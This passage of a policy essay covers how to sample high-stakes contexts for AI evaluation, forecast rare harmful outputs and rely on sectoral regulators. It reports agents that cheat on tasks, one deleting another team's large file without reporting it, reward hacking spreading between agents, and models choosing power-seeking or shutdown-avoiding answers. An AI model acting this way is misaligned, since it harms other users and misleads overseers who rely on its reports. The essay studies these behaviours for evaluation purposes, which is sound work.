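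## Choosing a sample of high-stakes contexts

The clinic's paired test covers one use of one chatbot, and nobody could run a test like that in every deployment context. But if most of the possible harm lies in a few kinds of context, assessors can test a sample from those and use the results to judge the rest. Drawing that sample is harder than sampling invoices from a company's books, because nobody has a complete list of what people do with Claude or ChatGPT.

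### Listing and ranking the candidates

The assessor therefore has to compile a list of candidate contexts. Usage logs are a natural place to start, but they leave out much of what companies do with the models, so the assessor should also interview people who work in the relevant fields. Legal lists add uses that legislators already regard as dangerous. Annex III of the AI Act covers eight areas, including education, employment, law enforcement and access to essential services such as credit. It doesn't mention a parent who asks a chatbot about a baby's fever, or a coding agent with permission to delete a company's files, so it can't replace logs and interviews. The assessor should list candidates generously and remove harmless ones later, because a context missing from the list can't be sampled.

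The next step is to rank the candidates by severity, exposure and reversibility. Severity is how badly an error could hurt one person, and exposure is how many people it could reach. Reversibility depends on whether somebody would notice the error in time and could undo it. Reversibility can separate uses that otherwise look alike. An AI that drafts bank transfers may make the same mistakes as one that sends them, but a clerk can correct a draft before sending it.

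Multiplying the three scores gives a simple ranking, but a context with a risk of death can then rank low because its exposure score is low. For example, a hospital pharmacy that uses a model to check doses for newborns has few patients, but it belongs near the top. A sensible rule is to put any context in which one error could kill someone into the high-risk group, whatever its other scores.

These scores leave out how likely the model is to fail. A large developer could help estimate this by running cheap automated trials in every context. The trials are weak evidence that a context is safe, but they are useful for ranking contexts if they predict failure better than guesswork.

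### Sampling by use or by harm

An assessor could skip the ranking and sample conversations at random from a log, so that common uses come up most often. This is a poor way to find rare and serious failures, though it requires no theory about what is dangerous, can turn up harms that nobody expected, and lets the assessor estimate how often a typical user meets a failure.

Suppose a million people a month ask a model to polish an email, and a thousand parents ask it about medicine doses for infants. The model fails 1% of the time in each use. A bad email does harm equivalent to $1, while a wrong dose does $100,000 of harm on average. The bad emails then cause $10,000 of harm a month, and the wrong doses cause $1 million. Sampling in proportion to use would pick emails 1,000 times as often as questions about doses, although the wrong doses do 100 times as much harm.

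Most reports of misbehaving AI agents also describe minor cases. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 such reports from public posts. An AI classifier rated 3.4% of them as severe, meaning irreversible or critical harm, and 79% as negligible or minor. A random sample of 100 would include about three severe cases. Nobody has verified the reports, and they come from GitHub, Hacker News and LessWrong, so they reveal little about agents in hospitals or banks.

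Sampling by possible harm has a different weakness because it relies on the assessor's estimates. An assessor who underestimates the possible harm in a context will rarely test it, and so may never discover the mistake. Assessors can therefore reasonably take most of the sample from the contexts they rank highly and draw some at random from the rest.

### What a sample of 100 can find

Before drawing a sample, the assessor divides the contexts into groups in which the model would probably fail for similar reasons. Useful criteria are which tools the model can use, how much the users know about the subject, and whether a person checks the output. The assessor should then choose contexts at random within each group. An assessor who picks the most worrying contexts instead may find more failures, but can't generalise from them to the rest.

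The groups need not get equal numbers of draws. A standard rule, associated with the statistician Jerzy Neyman, makes the number of draws from group *g* proportional to

*N*_g · *σ*_g

where *N*_g is the number of contexts in the group and *σ*_g is the standard deviation of harm among them. If two groups are equally large but harm varies four times as much in one of them, that group should get four fifths of the draws. A group in which every context is about equally safe needs only a few.

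To see how much the ranking matters, suppose that 45 of the 45,000 contexts in the earlier example are seriously unsafe, and that a test always recognises an unsafe context. If the assessor draws 100 contexts at random from the whole list, the probability of finding at least one unsafe context is

1 − (1 − 0.001)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.095

or about 10%. Now suppose that screening has placed 36 of the 45 in a high-risk group of 900. The assessor draws 100 contexts from this group and leaves 800 untested. The probability that all 36 are among those 800 is

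(800/900) · (799/899) · … · (765/865) ≈ 0.013

so the sample finds at least one with a probability of almost 99%.

| Contexts tested | Chance of finding at least one unsafe context | Average number found | Cost at $200,000 per field study |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 from all 45,000 | 10% | 0.1 | $20 million |
| 2,900 from all 45,000 | 95% | 2.9 | $580 million |
| 100 from the high-risk 900 | 99% | 4 | $20 million |
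| All of the high-risk 900 | 100% | 36 | $180 million |

Sampling is much better at showing that a problem exists than at finding every case. The 100 contexts sampled from the high-risk group include only about 4 of the group's 36 unsafe contexts, and another 9 unsafe contexts lie outside the group. To be 95% sure of finding all 36, the assessor would have to test 899 of the group's 900 contexts.

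The screening doesn't have to be very good to be worthwhile. If it had placed only 9 of the 45 unsafe contexts in the high-risk group, a sample of 100 from that group would still include at least one about two times in three. The tests don't have to be perfect either. If the group contains the original 36 but a test recognises an unsafe context only half the time, the chance of finding at least one is still about 88%, though the average number found drops to 2.

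Suppose the assessor finds four unsafe contexts among the 100. The best estimate is that 36 of the 900 are unsafe, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 10 to about 90. Learning why the four failed would be more useful. If three of them involved agents with permission to delete files, and 150 contexts in the group have that feature, the assessor should test those 150 next. That will probably find more of the remaining unsafe contexts than testing another 150 at random.

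Outside the high-risk group, the assessor learns much less. A further 100 draws from the other 44,100 contexts would have only a 2% chance of finding any of the 9 unsafe ones. If all 100 pass, the unsafe rate could still be up to 3% under the 3/*n* rule, or about 1,300 contexts. Such a sample can reveal only serious screening failures, so a clean result doesn't show that the screening went well.

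### Turning a use into a scenario

At this point a sampled context is only a label, such as "loan officers who have a model draft credit memos". A tester also needs to know what the user is trying to do, which documents and tools the model has, and what would count as a failure. *Towards Apples to Apples for AI Evaluations* (Choong, Greene and colleagues, May 2026), by researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and Carnegie Mellon University, describes a procedure for specifying such details. The procedure begins with a worksheet for recording the use, the sector, the people who use the system or feel its effects, the intended outcomes, the expected benefits and harms, and the measures of success.

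They discussed the worksheet with 17 experts from the US financial sector, in meetings that typically lasted an hour. The experts described six uses: defending against cyberattacks, helping software developers, bringing together evidence of financial crime, filing reports of suspicious activity, writing credit memos, and supporting staff in internal call centres. The researchers then had Claude Sonnet 4 expand these uses into scenarios in three steps:

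1. The model wrote titles and one-sentence descriptions. The researchers checked that each scenario was realistic and distinct from the others.
2. For the approved titles, the model added users, intended outcomes, benefits, risks and metrics, with NIST's list of generative AI risks as a guide. The researchers checked these for accuracy and completeness.
3. The model wrote a short story about someone using the system, along with an objective for the red team. The researchers checked whether both were ready for an evaluation.

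Reviewing after each step kept unrealistic titles from becoming full scenarios. Two researchers checked all 107 scenarios, about 18 for each use, and revised the prompts whenever the output was inconsistent. For example, a credit-memo scenario might describe a loan officer who uploads a company's accounts, and the red team would test whether a misleading document can make the model leave out a debt.

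The procedure is a convincing way to write many scenarios quickly, but the uses would be a poor sample of dangerous contexts, which they were not chosen to be. Choong and colleagues asked experts for their "top" uses, and the experts mostly named ones that could raise productivity. All six were internal, although the same experts stressed that the industry "can't get it wrong" with customers. The list therefore leaves out a chatbot that advises savers, even though the general-purpose filters in the Bloomberg study were likely to overlook bad investment advice. An assessor could correct this by asking experts which use would worry them most if it went wrong.

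The experts' employers included some of the five largest US financial institutions. Several experts noted that smaller firms rely more on outside vendors, so those firms may have different problems. Choong and colleagues also drafted a rubric for judging whether a scenario is complete, but had not yet formally tested it with experts. They wrote the scenarios for future evaluations, so it is not yet known how many real failures the scenarios can uncover.

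*Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification* (Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz, March 2026) proposes context specification, a slower method that examines a single workplace in more depth. A team collects documents such as policies and incident logs, interviews the people involved, and turns their concerns into things that can be measured. For example, if managers worry that staff rely too much on a tool, the team might decide to count how often staff overrule it. The result is a short document called a Context Brief.

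The hypothetical example is a publicly owned rail operator with 1,000 employees, which hires controllers for safety-critical posts. It plans to use a tool that ranks applicants, with a chatbot that answers recruiters' questions about them. According to the brief, the recruiters are short of time and have begun to trust the top-ranked candidates by default, and the ranking may not reward skill at managing disruptions, which rail controllers badly need.

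The brief helps testers decide which tests to run on a computer and which to run in the workplace. On a computer, a tester can give the tool two applications that differ only in an irrelevant detail and see whether the ranking changes. To learn whether recruiters read the chatbot's summary before the application, someone has to watch them work. Holmes and colleagues think that an AI model can help by summarising written policies, but that testers can usually learn about informal workarounds and time pressure only by talking to staff. They also warn that many organisations lack the skills for this work, and that internal documents are often incomplete or out of date.

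Writing a full Context Brief for each of 100 sampled contexts would take a lot of work. An assessor could use the worksheet for all of them and write briefs only where the harm depends mainly on how people respond to the model, as it does in recruitment.

### From the tested contexts to the rest

A set of scenarios can be good enough for comparing models even if it does not represent the contexts in which people use those models. Gray Swan, an AI security company, launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. The tracker includes a test of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. The score is the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, and Gray Swan has published it for 20 models. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that each variant runs five times. In one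 case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and did not report it.

OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest score, 0.8%, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 62.8%. A customer choosing between these two models has good reason to take the difference seriously. But Gray Swan's researchers wrote the scenarios themselves instead of drawing them at random from a list of real uses, so the score doesn't estimate how often an agent would cheat in a particular office. As with AM-Bench, a model can also have a low average but a high rate in one scenario. It would score 0.8% if it cheated in 20% of the runs of one scenario and never in the other 24.

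Cheating when little is at stake is a warning about settings where more is, according to a view quoted in Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (2026). InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) mentions some evidence for this, from research by Anthropic in which models that had learned to cheat during training went on to misbehave in more serious ways. This evidence is a reason to distrust a model that cheats on small tasks, but much weaker support for trusting one that doesn't, because a high-stakes context may involve stronger temptations or different tools.

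A single difference between the tested contexts and the rest can reverse the result. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents, built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated when working alone cheated most of the time after seeing a teammate do it. When the teammate's cheat was labelled "accepted", 94% of the agents that saw it cheated too. A sample of only solo tasks would miss this, so an assessor should sample agents that see one another's work as a separate group.

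Vaid's results also undermine the assumption that contexts fail independently. When agents moved to a new problem with an empty record of teammates' work, those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for those that had earlier seen an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. If a company's agents share their work across departments, a harmless shortcut in one department could therefore lead to a dangerous one in another.

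### Forecasting failures too rare to observe

Even a context in the sample can look safe because its failures are too rare to show up in the test. The 3/*n* rule then gives an upper limit on the failure rate but no estimate of it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more from a test with no failures by looking at how close each query came to causing one.

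A language model can give different answers to the same query, because it chooses its words partly at random. Jones and colleagues define a query's elicitation probability, *p*, as the probability that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A query with *p* = 1/10,000 will almost certainly look safe if a tester asks it once. The method uses the riskiest test queries to forecast how high *p* will go among a much larger number of queries after release:

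1. Measure or estimate *p* for each test query.
2. Convert each *p* into a score, *ψ* = −ln(−ln *p*), which rises as *p* rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, *ψ*(*n*) = *α* + *β* ln *n*, where *ψ*(*n*) is the score that only one query in *n* exceeds.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected after release, and convert the score back with *p* = e^(−e^(−*ψ*)).

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, which engineers have long used to plan for floods. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard shapes. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel shape, for which *ψ*(*n*) grows linearly with ln *n*.

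For example, suppose we estimate from the test that one query in 100 has a *p* above 10⁻⁶, and one in 1,000 has a *p* above 10⁻⁴. As *n* grows tenfold, the exponent shrinks by a factor of 1.5, from 6 to 4. If the line continues, the exponent will be about 2.7 for one query in 10,000 and 1.8 for one in 100,000. The riskiest of 100,000 queries would produce the unwanted behaviour about 1.7% of the time. A tester who asked 1,000 queries once each would almost certainly have seen no failures.

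Jones and colleagues tried this on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest *p* among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or roughly fiftyfold. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, was off by 2.4 orders of magnitude on average. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the Gumbel method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

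Another of their experiments comes closer to sampling deployment contexts. They generated 100,000 sets of instructions that told a model to act as an assistant in some field, such as sales or medicine, with a certain personality. They then gave the model multiple-choice questions in which one answer involved bad behavior, such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown. They used at most 1,000 sets of instructions to forecast the highest probability of the bad answer under any of as many as 90,000 sets. The average error was 5 percentage points, but it rose to 14 on questions where no set of instructions in the test had made the bad answer more likely than not. Developers most need a forecast in those cases. A model may also behave differently as an agent than its answers to multiple-choice questions suggest.

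The method needs accurate values of *p*, which take a lot of computation to obtain when *p* is tiny. In most of their experiments on dangerous substances, Jones and colleagues instead measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, although a model can phrase the same instructions in many ways. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (April 2026), Angell, Singhal and colleagues found a way to estimate the probability that a model gives any harmful answer, using less computation.

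They begin by altering the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They collect *k* answers from this unsafe version, have a judge mark each one as harmful (*h* = 1) or harmless (*h* = 0), and then correct for the alteration:

estimated *p* = (1/*k*) · Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) · P_original(*x*ᵢ) / P_unsafe(*x*ᵢ)

Here P_original(*x*ᵢ) and P_unsafe(*x*ᵢ) are the probabilities that the original and the unsafe version would give answer *x*ᵢ. If the unsafe version is 1,000 times as likely as the original to give a harmful answer, that answer gets a weight of 1/1,000. This technique, called importance sampling, matched the results of ordinary repeated sampling with between a tenth and a twentieth as many answers. About 500 answers were enough to estimate a probability of around 1 in 10,000.

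Angell and colleagues also showed that testing one answer per query can be misleading. They put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely response was harmful for 1.6% of the requests, but in 10,000 attempts at each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. Rewording a request could change *p* by several orders of magnitude. For a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes, the estimate of *p* for Phi-4 rose from about one in a million to 19% with the most effective of 25 rewordings, none of which was meant as an attack. A scenario that passes in one wording may therefore fail in another, so a tester should try several.

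To predict the worst case among queries that nobody has tested, they use the share *F*(*τ*) of test queries whose *p* is at most *τ*. The probability that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *τ* is

1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

If one test query in 1,000 exceeds the threshold, the probability that at least one of 1,000 new queries will do so is about 63%. Angell and colleagues estimated *F* from 30% of 7,725 reworded requests, and the formula predicted the results for the remaining 70% well. But the 7,725 were rewordings of only 309 requests, and the split was random, so almost every request probably had versions on both sides. This made the new queries much more like the old ones than they would be after a real release. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which developers of closed models rarely give to outside assessors.

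Both forecasts assume that future queries come from the same distribution as the test queries. Jones and colleagues suggest using past queries or a small trial release to make this roughly true. They acknowledge that attackers may adapt to the model and that users may use it in new settings. A forecast based on office workers' questions could be accurate for a million more of them and still be badly wrong once the model starts advising patients.

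### Missing uses, new uses and known tests

A sample from a log can easily miss rare uses. If a use makes up one in 100,000 conversations, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of missing it. Extreme value theory helps little here, because the tail of the observed queries may look nothing like the missing use. An assessor can search the whole log for signs of high stakes, such as mentions of doses, custody hearings or emergency shutdowns, and then sample from the matches. For uses that never enter the log, such as those on a hospital's own computers, the assessor has to ask the people who work there.

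New uses make a sample out of date. A model that gains the ability to operate a web browser can book travel or move money, and a list from the previous year will contain neither. It would be sensible to replace part of the sample at regular intervals and keep the rest. Repeating the old scenarios shows whether the model has changed, and the replacements cover new uses. When a model gains a major new tool, assessors should draw up a new list straight away, at least for the contexts in which the tool could do serious harm.

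A developer who knows the sample can prepare for it, even in good faith. A team that sees its model fail a published scenario will try to fix the problem, but the fix may not extend to similar contexts, as the experiments by Kutasov and colleagues suggest. Agents can also exploit a known sample by themselves. NIST uses the term "solution contamination" for cases in which an agent solves a task with information that it would not have in the realistic setting the test imitates. For example, if the answers to a scenario are on the internet, an agent with a browser may look them up.

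Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this prevents outsiders from judging whether the scenarios are realistic. Choong and colleagues argue for more openness about how evaluators choose and write scenarios. Assessors can more easily combine secrecy with openness if they publish the method and the list of groups, but draw the sample only after the developer has finished the model. Tax authorities similarly publish the rules but not the names of the people they will audit.

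Assessors can publish old scenarios once they have replaced them. They can also measure how much preparation has inflated a model's score by testing the model on old and new scenarios drawn from the same group. If the model passes 98% of the old ones and 90% of the new ones, and the new ones are no harder, assessors should rely on the 90%.

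## Relying on sectoral regulators

An assessor who samples contexts has to learn what counts as a serious error in each of them. Sectoral regulators, the public authorities responsible for a single field, already know this for their own fields. Medicines agencies know what evidence a treatment needs, financial supervisors know what makes investment advice unsuitable, and aviation authorities know which failures bring down aircraft. If each regulator oversaw the uses of AI in its field, nobody would have to examine every context, because governments divided most of the work among specialists long before general-purpose models existed.

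The procedure has four steps. Suppose a British bank wants a chatbot to answer customers' questions about their savings.

1. Find the authority with the remit. For the bank, this is mainly the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA).
2. Decide whether the use counts as a regulated product or activity. Explaining what a share is does not. Recommending that a customer buy shares in a particular company generally does.
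3. Apply the field's standard of evidence. A human adviser must be able to show that a recommendation suits the customer's finances, aims and tolerance for losses, so the bank has to show the same for the chatbot.
4. Set conditions. The bank might have to limit the chatbot to a few simple funds, or pass anyone with large debts to a human adviser.

These steps begin with the rules of finance, which the general-purpose filters in the Bloomberg study did not cover. The steps work less well if the customer asks ChatGPT the same question at home. No bank is involved, and OpenAI does not present itself as a financial adviser, so the procedure may stop at the second step.

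### Britain's policy of regulating use

The UK relied on this approach more openly than most countries. In a March 2023 white paper, the government gave existing regulators five principles to apply within their remits: safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and a way to contest decisions. A new central team would look for gaps and keep the regulators consistent. The government chose to regulate the use of AI because the level of risk depends on where and how people use it.

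The government still held this view for "the large majority of AI systems" in February 2024, when DSIT, the ministry for science and technology, published the consultation response *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024). For highly capable general-purpose systems, however, the government conceded three problems. A flaw in one model can cause harm across the economy, for instance if a biased model supports both healthcare and recruitment. No single regulator's remit covers such a model, because firms can build it into an "almost limitless variety" of products. And regulators mostly apply existing rules to deployers, who may be badly placed to identify, assess or reduce the risks. The government concluded that its approach might miss significant risks and leave developers unaccountable, and it expected that every country would eventually want binding rules for them.

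The first problem is partly that regulators would duplicate much of each other's work. A health regulator and an equality regulator could each discover the bias, but perhaps neither could make the developer correct the model. The third problem is more serious, and DSIT illustrated it with a fictional case. An accountancy firm called Count Your Pennies buys a recruitment tool from a British company, which built it on a foreign developer's model. The tool rejects a well-qualified applicant, who files a claim and learns that it discriminates. The foreign developer had trained the model on biased employment records. Equality law would usually hold the accountancy firm liable. It might reach the toolmaker in limited circumstances, such as when the toolmaker acted as the firm's agent, but it would be hard to apply to the developer.

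A small employer could hardly have found the bias by watching its own results. Suppose the tool shortlists 30% of men and 20% of women. With 50 applicants of each sex, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about 17 percentage points, so the 10-point gap could easily be due to chance. With 5,000 of each, the margin is 1.7 points. The toolmaker, which can combine results from many employers, is much better placed to notice the bias. The employer could still demand such figures before buying if it knew to ask for them.

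The government maintained that developers were subject to some existing law. DSIT noted that the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can enforce data-protection law against organisations whose AI processes personal data, that competition and consumer law covers developers as well as deployers, and that the medicines regulator can have unsafe medical devices removed from the market. It added that narrow systems are more likely than general ones to fit within an existing regulator's remit.

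Ministers offered £10 million to strengthen regulators' skills and tools. They also asked key regulators to publish their plans by 30 April 2024, including the AI risks in their fields and their current expertise, according to the UK government's *UK signals step change for regulators to strengthen AI leadership*. The government would not introduce binding rules for developers until it was confident that voluntary measures and existing powers were not enough, and that new rules would reduce risk without unduly harming innovation.

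### When a chatbot is a medical device

Whether the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software as a medical device depends largely on the software's intended use. Under the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, a product is generally a device if it is intended to diagnose, treat or prevent disease. FDA officials infer the intended use from the maker's claims and from how the maker designed and sells the product, so a disclaimer alone doesn't settle whether the product is a device.

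An app that a company advertises as a skin cancer detector is a medical device. A general assistant running the same model may give the same answer about the same photograph of a mole, but its developer has advertised it as a tool for writing, programming and answering questions. The FDA would have a much harder time showing that diagnosis was the assistant's intended use.

In the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, Congress also excluded some health software from the definition of a device. One exclusion covers software that encourages a healthy lifestyle and is unrelated to treating or preventing disease. Another covers some software that advises health professionals, provided they can review the basis for its recommendations and need not rely primarily on them. The second exclusion doesn't cover software that advises patients, which makes sense because few patients can judge the reasoning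 behind a diagnosis. But this means that a company that openly sells a diagnostic chatbot to patients faces FDA review, while a company whose general assistant gives them similar answers may not.

The FDA's guidance has not closed this gap. Its January 2025 draft, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, describes what the maker of an AI device should submit, such as evidence of how well it performs and plans for monitoring it, but applies only to products that count as devices. In January 2026 the agency revised *Clinical Decision Support Software* and *General Wellness*, which describe products that it does not regulate or for which it chooses not to enforce device requirements. Among other changes, it no longer intends to enforce those requirements against some software that gives a doctor a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate.

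That same month OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records. OpenAI described it as not intended for diagnosis or treatment, but people may use it for both anyway. That would carry the risks Hua and colleagues found when they sent vague messages to three general models.

It seems better for the FDA to review only the health features that developers build or promote for medical questions than to treat every widespread use as an intended one. The broader rule would make every popular chatbot a medical device and, by the same logic, a legal and financial adviser. This would revive the duty to foresee all uses that Hacker and colleagues criticised in the French draft of the AI Act. The narrower rule would not cover someone asking about a rash in an ordinary chat, but it would cover the products most likely to persuade people to rely on the answer.

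### Acne prescriptions in Utah

Narrowing a use can make it much easier to assess. In a state-approved pilot that began in Utah on 5 October 2026, an AI from Nolla Health issues new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit (Becker's Hospital Review, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026). The AI can choose only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin, which rules out isotretinoin, an oral acne drug that can cause severe birth defects.

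Oversight loosens in stages. If the physician finds no serious errors in *n* cases at a given stage, the 3/*n* rule gives an approximate 95% upper confidence limit on the rate of serious errors, provided the system stays the same and the physician recognises every error.

| Patients | Physician's role | 95% upper bound on the error rate if there are no errors |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 | Approves every prescription | 3% |
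| Up to the 500th | Reviews each decision afterwards | 0.6% |
| After the 500th | Checks a weekly sample | Depends on the size of the sample |

An upper bound of 0.6% would be alarming for a drug that can kill, but it is more tolerable for a cream that a patient can stop using if it irritates the skin. The order of the stages is also sensible because, when the least is known about the system, the physician can stop an error before it reaches a patient.

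The weekly sample is the weakest check. Suppose the AI issues 1,000 prescriptions a week, the physician reads 50, and an update introduces an error in 1% of cases. The first week's sample has a 39% chance of including an error. Over four weeks the chance rises to 87%, but by then about 40 patients have received a wrong prescription. The state could require a return to full review after every major update.

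Applying this method to every use of a general-purpose model would be expensive. Reviewing 500 cases in each of the 45,000 contexts in the earlier example would take 22.5 million reviews. Covering only the 900 high-risk contexts would take 450,000 reviews, or about 20 years of work for one person at five minutes each. That is feasible if companies that want permission pay for the reviews. But Utah could assess Nolla's AI because it had a defined job, and most contexts have no company applying for permission and no list of allowed answers.

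### Gaps and overlaps

On 4 February 2026 three British regulators testified to Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights about how well their remits cover AI (transcript in *Human rights and the regulation of AI*, 2026). Andrew Breeze of Ofcom, which regulates communications and online safety, could not immediately think of anything outside all three remits. He pointed out that the other two regulators, the ICO and the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC), work across the whole economy. But he described AI chatbots and image generators as new activities that "do not fall squarely" within online safety regulation.

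Breeze's first answer is true in a limited sense. The ICO can act wherever an organisation processes personal data, and the EHRC can act against discrimination by employers and service providers. Neither is responsible for checking whether medical or financial advice is correct. A chatbot could give bad advice and still satisfy both regulators, as long as it handled data lawfully and did not discriminate. This gap matters most for the many people who use ChatGPT outside work.

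Coverage is also uneven between fields. Mary-Ann Stephenson, who chairs the EHRC, told the committee that healthcare is well regulated and social security less so. She gave the example of the tax authority trying to find parents still claiming child benefit after leaving the country. In 63% of the cases, she said, they had not permanently left. Some had never taken their flight, and others had come home through Ireland and across the land border. Someone who knew how families in Northern Ireland travel could have predicted the second error, but this knowledge was unlikely to help unless somebody had a duty to ask for it.

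Elsewhere, several authorities share responsibility for the same use. A recruitment tool like the one that rejected Ms Smith concerns the ICO because it processes applications and the EHRC because it may discriminate. A companion chatbot that starts acting as a therapist could concern both health and online safety regulators. When responsibilities overlap, one authority may notice what another missed, but each may also wait for the others to act, or they may give companies conflicting instructions. Ofcom and the ICO share an office and belong to the same forum of digital regulators, but Computer Weekly counted at least 13 UK regulators with remits relating to AI and none dedicated to it.

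The EU has tried to resolve some overlaps through legislation. During negotiations on amending the AI Act in 2026, the European Parliament wanted to move some or all product laws into a group where AI requirements come mainly through the sector's own rules. Member states opposed this almost unanimously, according to an April note from the Council of the EU. In the end, only the machinery law moved. For several other products, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) lets the Commission limit particular AI Act requirements where sectoral law already gives equivalent protection. This is slower than moving all the laws together, but it makes officials compare the protections before they limit a requirement.

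### Staff, money and powers

A regulator can do little with its remit if it lacks the staff to exercise it. At the February hearing, Breeze said that Ofcom had around 100 technology experts and around 60 specialists in AI and machine learning, and that it had the resources to keep up. The EHRC was much worse off. Its budget had stayed at £17.1 million since 2012, when that was the minimum for its statutory functions, and it had taken on new duties in the meantime. Stephenson called this a 35% cut over ten years (presumably after inflation).

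If 13 regulators equally shared the £10 million that the government announced in 2024, each would get less than £800,000. The whole sum would pay for roughly 60 field studies at the $200,000 per study assumed earlier. Regulators can require companies to supply evidence instead of doing all the testing themselves, but they need enough expertise to recognize poor evidence.

Regulators with money and expertise may not act either. Finance has some of Britain's best-established regulators, and 75% of UK financial firms use AI. But in January 2026 the House of Commons Treasury Committee accused the FCA, the Bank of England and the finance ministry of a "wait-and-see approach" (Sagar, 2026, *Regulators and govt are ‘not doing enough’ to manage AI risks*). The committee thought this approach exposed consumers and the financial system to harm, according to HFW's *AI in financial services*.

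Many regulators also cannot carry out the fourth step, setting conditions, before a product reaches the public. Baroness Chakrabarti, a member of the human rights committee, compared AI to medicines, which no developed country would allow to be sold without a specialised regulator. She asked the witnesses whether they could approve or refuse a new AI product in advance. Stephenson said the EHRC could not. William Malcolm said organisations must consult the ICO about some high-risk uses of personal data, but the ICO cannot veto them. Unlike a medicines regulator, which can wait for a company to prove its case, the ICO and the EHRC often have to find the problem first.

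### Britain since 2024

The UK government promised a law for developers of the most powerful models but repeatedly delayed the proposal. In evidence to a parliamentary committee in October 2025, a witness expected the law to do little about systems such as ChatGPT because it would cover "tomorrow's models, not today's", a phrase the witness attributed to the government. In February 2026, the minister for AI told Parliament that existing laws assign the same responsibilities whether a product uses AI or simple statistics. He saw the AI Security Institute's tests as complementing regulators' work.

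The Joint Committee on Human Rights disagreed in its September report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It called the law "patchy and confused" and objected that powerful developers could pass liability to deployers, who often have fewer resources and are less able to prevent harm. The government itself had described this problem with Ms Smith's case. The committee wanted an AI bill and a new regulator. Its 20 recommendations included due diligence duties for developers as well as deployers, according to *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers on AI* (Rijo, 2026).

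Ministers avoided a firm commitment. A spokesperson said that nobody should assume the existing framework would "always be sufficient" (*UK leaves door open to further AI regulation*, Business Quarter, 2026). Narayan (2026), the minister for AI, wrote to another committee that the full range of interventions remained under consideration. In October the government proposed an addition to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems (Smith, 2026, *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*). This could help with the foreign developer in Ms Smith's case, though a power in a cybersecurity law may be poorly suited to dealing with discrimination.

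On 18 November the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) listed ten gaps in the rules for the most capable models, including that the state has no legal right to examine them, that incident reports are not mandatory and that the state cannot stop a release. The AI Security Institute is not a regulator and depends on companies' cooperation. Two days later the government replied to the human rights committee and again emphasised specialist regulators. On 30 November Prime Minister Andy Burnham told MPs that he wanted an international agreement before a dedicated AI law and hoped to conclude the agreement at the G20 summit in November 2027, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). He accepted that the cybersecurity bill did not fully address the challenges of AI.

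Almost three years after the British government conceded that sectoral regulators might miss significant risks from general-purpose models, Britain had no law aimed at their developers. An international agreement could make such a law more effective, since most of the leading developers are abroad. But an agreement would not give the Equality and Human Rights Commission more staff or decide who regulates a companion chatbot, and the government could do both without waiting for the G20.

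### Authorities that work across sectors

An authority with a broad remit can investigate a developer without first deciding which sector its model belongs to. The US Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices in most of the economy, though not against banks. Misleading consumers about a company's safeguards, for example, is deceptive. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that its benefits do not outweigh.

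In mid-October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*. Anthropic said the investigation could lead to significant costs and to changes in how it designs its models.

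These inquiries could give a public authority internal evidence that a chatbot's deployer would rarely obtain, although a subpoena does not show that a company broke the law. A change to the model could also help in every sector at once. But the FTC's general powers are a weaker alternative to specialised standards. The agency can compare a company's promises with its conduct, but a company that promises little is harder to accuse of deception, and proving unfairness may require the knowledge of medicine or finance that sectoral regulators have. The agency also usually acts after a product is on the market.

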